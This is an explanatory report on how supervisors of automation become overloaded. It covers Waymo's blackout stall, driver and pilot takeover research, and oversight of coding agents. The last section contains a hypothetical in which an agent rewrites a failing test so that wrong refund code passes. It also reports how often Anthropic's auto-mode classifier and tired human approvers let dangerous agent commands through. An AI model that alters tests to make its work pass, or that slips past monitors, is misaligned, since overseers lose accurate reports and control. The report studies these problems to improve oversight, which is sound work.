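When the supervisors pressed for details, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told them that the company analyses demand for assistance closely and can increase the supply of assistants to match, KQED reported. This system did not prevent the backlog on 20 December. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said that the company had since improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not give numbers. Supervisor Myrna Melgar later called Waymo's support operation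 adequate day to day but not in a disaster.

### What companies kept to themselves

Waymo at first refused to tell regulators publicly even how many stops there had been. Its representative cited trade secrets at a conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily released the figure three weeks later.

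In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote assistants intervene. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate utilisation for any of these fleets, on an ordinary day or during a blackout.

Most of the companies did disclose latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. One-way averages ran from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, where half its assistants work. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office treats these differences as a safety risk, and they could be one when a moving car needs urgent advice. They had almost no bearing on the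 blackout, because an extra tenth of a second is trivial when a car waits minutes for a free assistant, and latency doesn't include that wait. This makes Jain's claim that the assistants' location made no difference that night plausible, although the city has no data to check it.

Several companies, including Waymo, told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over or otherwise reach a safe state if they can't communicate with an assistant quickly enough. Yet some of Waymo's cars waited at junctions during the blackout. This is likely because the fallback responds to a broken or slow connection, whereas these cars were connected to people who were busy. Waymo has not confirmed this.

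In the standard levels of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better description of a car that simply stops in a live traffic lane until an assistant replies, where a human driver would not. His argument depends on whether stopping in the lane counts as a fallback at all, and it plainly wasn't a safe one for the ambulance near Natoma Street.

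### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo says its cars handled most dark signals well, but that the scale of the outage and a cautious rule together led to more requests than its staff could promptly answer. It has changed the rule so that staff can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there ask for confirmation less often. Jain went further at the hearing, saying that cars that meet dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also added the alert for sudden surges, trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to triage operational problems.

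As in the earlier queue example, letting cars cross junctions without advice when the traffic lights are out should work better than hiring more staff. It also removes a human check at junctions where the car's confidence was low enough to trigger a request for advice. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, welcomes that trade-off and told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without confirmation. That check was fallible, since a Waymo car once illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. The new rule helps only during traffic-light outages, and only if staff mark the right area early enough.

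Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, blamed management more than software. He told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as cars began having problems. Cooper said at the hearing that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

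The timeline gives Koopman a good deal of support. By 3 pm Waymo's facilities had lost power and city dispatchers were already calling, so the company had almost three hours to act. The hotline had also already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text. But an earlier suspension would have had problems too. Cars must cross the city to reach a depot, some of the company's facilities had no power, and a video from that evening shows robotaxis with their blinkers on crowding the street outside one depot. Telling cars to park where they were while traffic was still moving might have been safer than recalling them.

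Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman told Cyprus Mail that they favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman worries that after an earthquake, thousands of stopped cars might block roads that ambulances need. Backup assistants would help only if communications survived. Otherwise, each car would depend entirely on its own fallback, so regulators would also need to require that cars can get out of the way unaided.

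The city asked Waymo to link its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, so that cars would stay away from a fire without anyone having to answer a phone. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. California's rules have since begun to address emergency communication, including a 30-second limit for answering first responders.

### Later stoppages

Waymo's cars stalled in groups again in 2026, for different reasons. On 4 July, dozens were stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A car that drains its battery in a jam blocks the road for longer, a kind of cascade that can happen even when no assistant is overloaded. In November, the company paused service in the city after several robotaxis failed to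 get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

Neither report attributes the stoppage to a backlog of requests, so they aren't evidence that the December fixes failed. They do show that those fixes were narrow, since marking a blackout doesn't help with a flood. *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, published by The Next Web, reports that the federal road safety regulator has documented a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with first responders.

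The largest comparable stoppage outside the United States had yet another cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service got stuck in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and attributed the disruption to a suspected "system failure", according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police for help. Nobody was hurt, though local media reported that some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours.

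Passengers in Wuhan did not get help quickly. Baidu's support staff may have had more calls than they could answer, but no published finding shows this, and any overload may have come after the stoppage without causing it. If a shared fault disabled all the cars at once (a common-cause failure), extra remote assistants could have done little, because the cars could not have acted on their advice. In San Francisco, most of the stopped cars could still drive, so earlier answers from remote assistants would have freed at least some of them.

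## What happens to a person who must take over from automation in a car or cockpit?

A person who takes over a moving car or aircraft has to work out what is going on while already responsible for the vehicle. A robotaxi that gets no answer from a remote assistant can stop, which is bad for traffic but usually gives the assistant time to think. A car at 70 mph covers 31 metres every second, and an airliner can't stop in flight.

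People who have been watching automation, or doing something else while it works, tend to notice problems later and handle them worse than people who were in control all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It can affect people who have had almost nothing to do as well as people who are busy.

### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading the news on her phone while her car's level 3 system steers and brakes. At this level, she may look away but must take over on request. The lane markings end at some roadworks ahead, and the car sounds a chime. She has to notice the chime, look up at the road, and understand the situation, for example that her lane is closed and a van is coming up beside her. She then puts the phone down, takes the wheel, and steers or brakes. She may need some time before she drives as steadily as she would have without the automation.

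These stages overlap and can happen out of order. The driver may grab the wheel before she has looked up, for example. The most common measure, takeover time, runs from the request (or the event that makes a takeover necessary) to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition. Takeover time leaves out the last stage, in which the driver regains stable control, and it doesn't show whether she understood the situation before she acted. The time budget is how long she has after the request before the automation reaches its limit.

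### Why hands on the wheel prove little

Researchers disagree about where the return of the driver's hands belongs in this sequence. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes one scheme, in which the takeover begins when the driver's hands and feet return to the controls and ends when she brakes or turns the wheel. In other studies, timing stops as soon as the hands are back. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer to stop timing at the first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%.

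Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time drivers need to get into position hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. If so, a car that checks only for hands gets nearly the same signal from a driver facing an empty road and one facing a pile-up. The 2-degree threshold is stricter, but a startled driver who jerks the wheel would pass it too. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath used a simulator to study when drivers had regained both physical and cognitive control during takeovers, since the two may not return at the same time.

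Checking that a driver's hands are on the wheel also doesn't ensure that she is supervising the car. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites 103 interviews with Tesla users, who reported that drivers easily got round the hands-on-wheel check or misunderstood it. The paper also quotes guidance from the US road safety regulator that a very capable level 2 system, which needs constant supervision, may look the same to the average driver as a level 3 system. So a driver could hold the wheel as required and still assume that the car is monitoring the road for her.

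### Forty seconds to steady steering

The best evidence on the last stage comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a study in a motion-based simulator. It reports results for 37 drivers, although its figures (46 participants, 12 with missing data) would leave 34. The drivers travelled along a gently curving motorway while automation handled speed and steering. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes for a minute of manual driving. In another, it switched off whenever a driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more.

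Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds of either kind of handoff. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. In that time, a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre. Whether a driver had her hands on the wheel after three seconds would be a poor guide to how well she would steer for the next thirty.

After the regular switch-offs, which drivers could predict, they kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road. After switch-offs that followed a long look away, their gaze wandered for up to 40 seconds. The second system was meant to bring inattentive drivers back to the road, and about half of them did learn to keep their eyes forward by the third switch-off. But it handed over control just when the driver was least prepared, which shows that a system can track a person's attention accurately and still use the information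 badly.

Some of the differences were weak. Averaged over the whole minute, drivers looked at the road centre about equally often in both drives, and the difference in how much they wandered within the lane was not statistically significant. The handoffs in this analysis also involved no sudden hazard, so 40 seconds is how long drivers took to settle on an undemanding road. In heavy traffic they might concentrate harder and settle sooner, or take longer.

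### How quickly do drivers respond?

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range reflects how much time people had. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low, so a long takeover time may mean only that the driver saw no need to hurry.

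Some of the studies changed one condition and held the rest constant, which gives a better idea of causes:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower | six or more |
| Device in the driver's hands | 1.33 seconds slower | six or more |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower | six or more |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster | six or more |
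| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower | five or fewer |
| Other traffic present | 0.49 seconds slower | five or fewer |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster | five or fewer |
| Request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster | five or fewer |

Wickens's theory of separate resources would predict the advantage of sound and vibration. Using a handheld device adds far more delay than doing a visual task with free hands, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down.

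Most of these experiments set a deadline for taking over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without one, such as a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, and resumed or gave up control when the car prompted them. They took substantially longer to resume control than drivers in earlier studies, and the newspaper readers were slower and more variable than the others.

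*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared what appear to be the same 26 drivers in the simulator with 12 people who drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways. Prompts to switch control came every 30 to 45 seconds, and the researchers told everyone to comply only when it felt safe. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator (range 1.97 to 25.75) and 3.08 seconds on the road (range 1.21 to 15.41). Returning control to the automation took about as long, with medians of 4.20 seconds in the simulator and 3.18 seconds on the road.

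At 70 mph, the median driver on the road would travel about 96 metres before taking over, and the slowest nearly half a kilometre. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of takeover times, not just the average. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues supports this advice. It found that experimental conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have a wider spread of times (correlation 0.82). If a designer adds the same margin to every average, the slowest drivers will be most at risk in the conditions that slow everyone down.

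### Simulators and real cars

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The difference of about 1.5 seconds between Eriksson's simulator and the motorway is an unreliable measure of how much simulators exaggerate, because the tests differed in other ways. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a central screen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and a safety driver beside them.

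Eriksson and colleagues report strong correlations between times in the simulator and on the road, and conclude that simulators are good at showing relative effects. But they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, so the correlations show that the two distributions have similar shapes, not that a driver who is slow in a simulator would be slow on a motorway. The study couldn't have tested that anyway, because different people drove in the two settings.

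Professional test drivers take over much faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google figure of 0.84 seconds, from 272 automation failures on public roads. Those drivers watch for failures as part of their job, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

Some cars might request a takeover too late for even the fastest drivers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real vehicles reached the limits of their lane-keeping. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds. When the request comes this late, it hardly matters how busy the driver is.

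Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers grasp the situation poorly in that time and that it may not meet most drivers' needs in real traffic. Studies that recommended a time budget set it, on average, six seconds above the average takeover time, which leaves drivers time to choose and carry out a manoeuvre after they first touch the brake. Drivers may dismiss very early requests as false alarms, so some designers split the request into two steps.

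### Does a busy driver take over more slowly?

Evidence conflicts on whether mental load before a takeover delays it. Liang and colleagues conclude that tasks unrelated to driving, especially mentally demanding ones, tend to lengthen takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that tasks that occupy working memory had no significant effect. Average takeover time was slightly shorter with such tasks (2.60 seconds) than without them (2.78 seconds).

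Part of the explanation may be that takeover time measures only how quickly a driver first responds. A driver who is doing sums in her head, with her eyes on the road and her hands free, can probably brake as quickly as anyone. Any impairment would then be in her understanding of the situation. She might not realize there is a van beside her, for example, and takeover time would not show that. This is an inference, and testing it would require experiments that measure understanding as well as speed.

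Self-rated workload may also fail to show that a driver needs more time to take over. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, people who read a newspaper were slower to take over, yet their workload scores suggested that the load was about right. A car that relied on such scores would not have given the newspaper readers more time.

Researchers have studied underload even less. Zhang and colleagues thought drowsiness and the length of the automated drive were likely to matter, but left both out of their meta-analysis because many studies did not record them. They therefore couldn't test Young and Stanton's claim that capacity shrinks during quiet periods. Frequent prompts make this harder to study, because people's attention doesn't drift very far in the 30 to 45 seconds between them.

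The 2026 hazard-monitoring experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring understanding, though nobody took control. Participants monitored either a car with eight vehicles around it or a drone with 14 others at three heights. They rated the drone task as more demanding and said they understood it less. In every condition, people who found the situation more demanding also reported a higher workload. Participants had no time limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether this extra load would have delayed a takeover.

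The vibrating vest raised participants' ratings of their overall awareness even when the researchers switched the screens off, but their ratings of their own understanding did not rise significantly. The higher awareness ratings may have been accurate, since the vest pointed to each hazard. But such ratings call for caution, because Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that links this questionnaire more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge. A driver might likewise feel ready to take over before she is.

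### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the work left to people more difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers often automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers can't work out how to automate, including the rare and difficult cases. Operators must also watch for those cases, and people are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

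After years of monitoring the plant, an operator who was an expert at running it by hand may be close to a beginner for lack of practice. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and Bainbridge noticed that they came to work a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the operator has to act on very little information. She concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

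Drivers in the table above were a second faster at their second takeover, which is a small sign that practice helps, though they may also just have been expecting it. Either way, an experiment can include a dozen takeovers in twenty minutes, while a private driver may go months without one.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a system moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out. More automation improved performance while everything worked, and it tended to reduce workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse, and they had been less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing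 information.

Automation can reduce accidents even if it makes people worse at taking over. Suppose it removes nine out of ten dangerous situations and makes a person twice as likely to mishandle the tenth. Accidents would still fall by 80%. Bainbridge's argument is about the person in the tenth situation, who is less prepared than before.

People can also keep in practice by taking over before they have to. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 26 safety drivers of automated vehicles, who often braked, steered or took over early because they had learned where the software was weak. This probably prevented some crashes, but it can also hide the weaknesses from the manufacturer, much as Woods found that staff hide bottlenecks by working around them.

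### China Airlines 006

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until it can no longer compensate. This happened on 19 February 1985 to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, about ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. The outer engine on the right wing lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described what followed in its 1986 accident report.

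With less thrust on the right, the nose swings to the right and the right wing tends to drop. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further and further, until it could turn it no more and the aircraft began to roll right. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed while the flight engineer tried to restart the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. It fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered it at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

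The position of the control wheel showed the autopilot's load, meaning how much of its control over roll it had already used. A pilot flying by hand would have felt this, but a captain watching the airspeed could easily miss it. The autopilot had no information about what the captain was paying attention to.

Workload is only part of the explanation. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His not using the rudder was a matter of flying technique. It was also the middle of the night in Taipei, and the investigators considered fatigue. During the dive, the crew thought their attitude indicators had failed because the extreme angles they showed seemed impossible.

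A Comair commuter plane crashed near Detroit in January 1997 after a similar sequence, killing all 29 people on board. Ice on the wings made a left turn steepen, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to oppose it. No warning sounded when the bank passed 25 degrees, the steepest the autopilot would command. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected, and within two seconds the wheel had swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left. The pilots began to correct the roll within a second, faster than almost any driver in the takeover experiments, but the aircraft was already out of control.

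### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots had to take over. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and everyone on board died.

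According to the 2012 final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. Merat's drivers had needed almost as long just to steer steadily on a quiet motorway, though drivers and airline pilots can be compared only loosely.

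The crew received a series of alarms and messages about the effects of the blocked probes, but none clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. No instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight director, a display that suggests where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes suggested pointing the nose up.

Then the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Its software treated the angle measurement as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the aircraft had slowed enough for the readings to fall below that limit. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning sounded again. Raising the nose, which was the wrong thing to do, could silence it. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning first stopped, so he had to work out the situation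 without its most important signal.

The co-pilots were surely under a heavy load, but nobody measured it, so the investigators could only infer it from the recordings. They also had other explanations. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there, which is close to the loss of practice Bainbridge described. The two sidesticks were not linked, so one pilot could not feel what the other was doing. The BEA also criticised how the co-pilots divided their tasks when the captain left.

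An earlier warning might have saved the China Airlines crew from their dive, but it would probably have helped less here because the probes iced up so suddenly. The speed readings were unreliable for only about a minute. If the co-pilots had kept the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on until the readings returned.

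## How do people and language-model agents overload each other?

A programmer who supervises coding agents gets two kinds of work from them. During a task, they ask her permission to run commands and change files. At the end, they submit their code for her to review as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that joins the shared code once someone merges it.

Suppose a programmer has four agents running one morning, and one of them is moving an online shop's refunds to a new payment system. By eleven o'clock, that agent's context window holds forty files, several long error messages and her nine o'clock instruction to leave the customer database alone. Then an automated test of the agent's code fails. The new system counts in cents, so the test expects a refund of 1999, but the code returns 19.99. The agent concludes that the test is out of date and asks permission to change it. She has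 already approved thirty harmless requests and is busy reading another agent's code, so she approves this one too.

The test now passes, although a customer who is owed €19.99 would get about 20 cents. The agent's context contains the wrong unit, a test that supports it, and her approval. The agent uses the same unit in the refund emails and the monthly accounts, and at three o'clock it submits a pull request that changes 25 files instead of six. The other agents have finished too, so she has less time for each file. If she merges the refund code after a quick look, the other agents will find the wrong unit in the shared code tomorrow.

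### Do errors in the context breed more errors?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a language model becomes less accurate once its context contains its own mistakes. Each model received a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

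Long tasks are hard even if accuracy never changes. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with even odds is:

steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a task without an error falls to about 50% after 69 steps. At 98% accuracy, it falls to about 50% after 34 steps. A small loss of accuracy partway through a task can therefore matter a great deal, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over successive turns.

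The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, which is an effect of length, and worse still when the history contained errors. Three much larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost unaffected by length but still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a string of errors that may be another error.

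The reasoning versions of Qwen3, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped much less. Gemma3 improved at first, but the checking filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then fell more sharply. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

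Current coding agents generally run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning may be a minor problem for them. But the test of reasoning versions covered only one family of models from 2025 and one artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such a run were correct is subjective. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found in an exploratory analysis of coding-agent records that earlier incidents helped predict later ones, though a difficult task could cause both.

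Even a model that is immune to self-conditioning could miss the refund error, because it could do every later calculation correctly and still refund everyone in the wrong unit. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This was a sensible way to isolate new errors, but it leaves out inherited ones, like the error that the programmer approved and the agent will inherit.

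### Long contexts and lost instructions

The effect of length alone may be shrinking. In the same experiment, it almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, at least up to 100 turns. However, 100 turns of one word and one number take up only a small part of a context window, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that has read forty files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides weak evidence that the length of the input alone still harms newer models' performance. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described, performed better when it received only the user's messages and the agent's commands than when it also received the agent's own remarks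 and the output of its tools. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and that it leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The evidence is weak because the comparison can't separate these explanations.

Shortening the context can also remove something important. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they kept only the most recent turns, and the fewer they kept, the more it improved. That works for a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the refund task, the same method would delete the two-hour-old instruction about the customer database.

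Many agent systems summarise older text instead of deleting it. A summary could still leave out the instruction, or weaken it to something like "be careful with the database". Sinha and colleagues did not test summaries, so their results don't show whether this happens or how often. If it did, the remaining text would not show that an instruction was missing, so the agent would have no reason to ask about it. A separate check with access to the programmer's original messages might catch the forbidden action.

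### Why do people approve dangerous commands?

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people to stop paying close attention after they have approved many requests. Anthropic published data on it in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. The figure in the company's earlier post was 93%.

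Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they evidently do push back on some requests. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic also had an outside research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

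Fatigue can explain only part of this, because testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh, compared with 95% after they had answered many requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. Anthropic doesn't say how the firm chose when the dangerous command would appear, so testers who got through 50 requests before seeing it may simply have been the fastest clickers.

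The experiment measured what people approved and how many requests they had answered, but not their cognitive load. It does suggest that people differ from models, because the testers got worse after a run of harmless requests, whereas the models in Sinha's experiment got worse after a run of errors. People could therefore be more likely to miss a mistake from an agent that is nearly always right.

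Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads.

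In an earlier post, Anthropic was more cautious about the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at the company, and Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. There were only about nine misses, but this is the closest anyone has come to observing one approval make the next mistake more likely. In the refund task, the programmer's permission to change one test might be mistaken for permission to change others.

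### Fewer requests, less attention

Many users had already found ways to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. This is a crude form of load shedding because it drops requests about dangerous actions along with the unimportant ones.

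Experience also changes how people supervise. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives figures from Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising. They may have saved their attention for moments when something looked wrong, which would be reasonable, but a count of interruptions doesn't show how many such moments they missed. In the text that The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic notes that part of the change may have come from settings,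 because Claude Code then asked for approval by default and users had to learn how to turn that off.

Auto mode reduces the number of approval requests without relying on a tired person to choose which ones matter. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each one.

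After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to decide. By then the user may not have looked at the task for an hour, and the agent has repeatedly tried things it shouldn't do. Merat's driving simulator had a similar weakness when it returned control to drivers because they had looked away. Programmers may handle these late requests badly, but that is an inference, since Anthropic's figures don't cover them separately.

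People who monitor security alerts have a comparable problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a sailor on a submarine who watches a network of nearly a thousand nodes. Signs of an intrusion appear in the same list as alerts about outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear. Learning which types are usually harmless is rational, but it fails when an alert of one of those types signals a real threat. If an AI system attaches its reasoning to every alert, the sailor also has more to read.

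Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said they couldn't deal with 67% of them. These figures are self-reported and don't show how well the teams judged the alerts they did examine. The submarine paper sets out a design and tested no operators, so its central claim, that conditions on board can predict when people will review alerts badly, is a hypothesis.

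### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

The best data on the code that arrives at the end of a task come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They did so in the tenth month, by which time the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

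The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. He and colleagues call the increase per reviewer a doubling of load, but they counted pull requests and did not measure anyone's cognitive load.

The count also overstates how much more people reviewed, because the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Allowing for this, the number of pull requests per reviewer rose by roughly 60%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19%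 to 84%.

Delays across all merged pull requests fell mostly because the company sent fewer of them through written human review, which was slower. Among those that did receive a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first commit to merge at the peak. That figure later fell to about 73 hours, still above the 63 hours before the surge.

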